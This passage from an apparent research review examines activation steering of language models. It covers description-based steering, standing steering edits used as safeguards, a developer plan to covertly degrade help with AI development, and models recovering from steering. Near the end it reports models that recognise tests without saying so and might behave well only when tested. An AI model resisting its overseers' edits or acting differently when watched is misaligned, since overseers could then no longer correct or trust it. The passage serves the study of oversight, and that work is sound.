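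The descriptions usually get the general theme right but sometimes contain false details, such as the name of a king who isn't in the text. The reconstruction loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep them readable by first training both models on summaries and then penalising large departures from that starting point.

Steering with a description brings addition back. A researcher edits the text, rebuilds a representation from both versions, and takes the difference Δ. The edit is then

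h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 as it was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse, and the carrots to cheese, and steered at the line break. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the steering succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

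A success rate of one half is enough to show that the representation at the line break influences the rhyme, which was the purpose of the experiment, but it would be far too low for a safeguard. As with an SAE, training does not take the effects of edits into account.

### Steering as a standing control

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien et al., 2024) reports an early measurement of how much a standing edit can reduce a model's general performance. Strengthening refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made it better at resisting attempts to talk it into harmful answers but lowered its scores on general benchmarks, even on questions unrelated to refusal.

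In later results, the damage to other abilities varies greatly with the edit. Bao and colleagues' vectors almost eliminated arithmetic ability when applied at every token, while suppressing refusal directions in Opus 4.6 had no significant effect on its performance on Anthropic's two sets of biology questions. But that edit was weak and in the opposite direction, so it doesn't show that strengthening refusal now does little damage.

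Developers can limit the loss of ability from steering by applying it only when a separate classifier flags a request. In June 2026, Anthropic announced a safeguard for Claude Fable 5 that could have worked this way. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original plan, which was to make the model less effective at helping develop frontier AI models, using methods such as steering vectors and changes to the prompt, without telling the user. Because this loss of ability was intentional, most users would have been unaffected only if the classifier rarely flagged legitimate requests.

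Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours after a strong public reaction, and it now visibly routes flagged requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the card described the initial safeguards. The reversal was a response to criticism, so it doesn't show whether steering would have worked.

Developers also need to retest a standing edit whenever they train the model further. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. A feature that passed all five tests in one version could fail them in the next, even if its label still fitted.

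### Whether models will counteract steering

Larger models might also recover from an edit while it is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while adding an unrelated SAE feature to every generated token. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average. With a feature for body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better answer.

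Llama-3.3-70B restarted in this way in 7.4 per cent of responses and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent. The other four models improved their answers in less than 1 per cent of responses. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. An instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of improvement to 14.8 per cent.

Much of this recovery comes from the model reading its own text, not from detecting the edit. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model. But recent on-topic words explained only about half of the improvement after a correction. Some of the rest may come from the correction itself, which states in the text that the earlier topic was wrong.

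The evidence that resistance grows with size is weak. Only one model resisted at a substantial rate, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did not. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers also took features from an SAE trained on layer 50 but added them at layer 33, which makes the comparison with the other models less direct. However, steering it with contrastive vectors gave a similar rate of 3.6 per cent. The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it would miss cases where a model returned to the subject without comment.

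*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the useful range of steering strengths will shrink as models improve, because models will recover from weak edits and become incoherent under edits strong enough to prevent recovery. It reports a small test in which Gemma 3 models were steered to call the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. Smaller models gave this wrong answer at some strengths, but larger ones became incoherent before they gave it.

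The test used a simple vector from one pair of words, and the author suspects that it is especially hard to make a model state false facts. Larger models may store facts more redundantly, which would make those facts harder to override even if the models have no mechanism for resisting steering. A commenter suggests that better vectors might overcome the problem. Wu, Yu and colleagues' trained vectors scored slightly higher on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model than on the 12-billion-parameter one, although that task was to bring up a topic rather than state something false.

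Experiments on test awareness are closer to the author's example because they try to make a model treat an artificial situation as real. Their edits still changed behaviour in Mythos Preview, but Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, too, often recognises tests and doesn't always mention it. If such a model recovered from the edit partway through a test, it might again be behaving well because it was being tested. Researchers would therefore need to measure its awareness throughout each response, not only check that the edit worked at the start.
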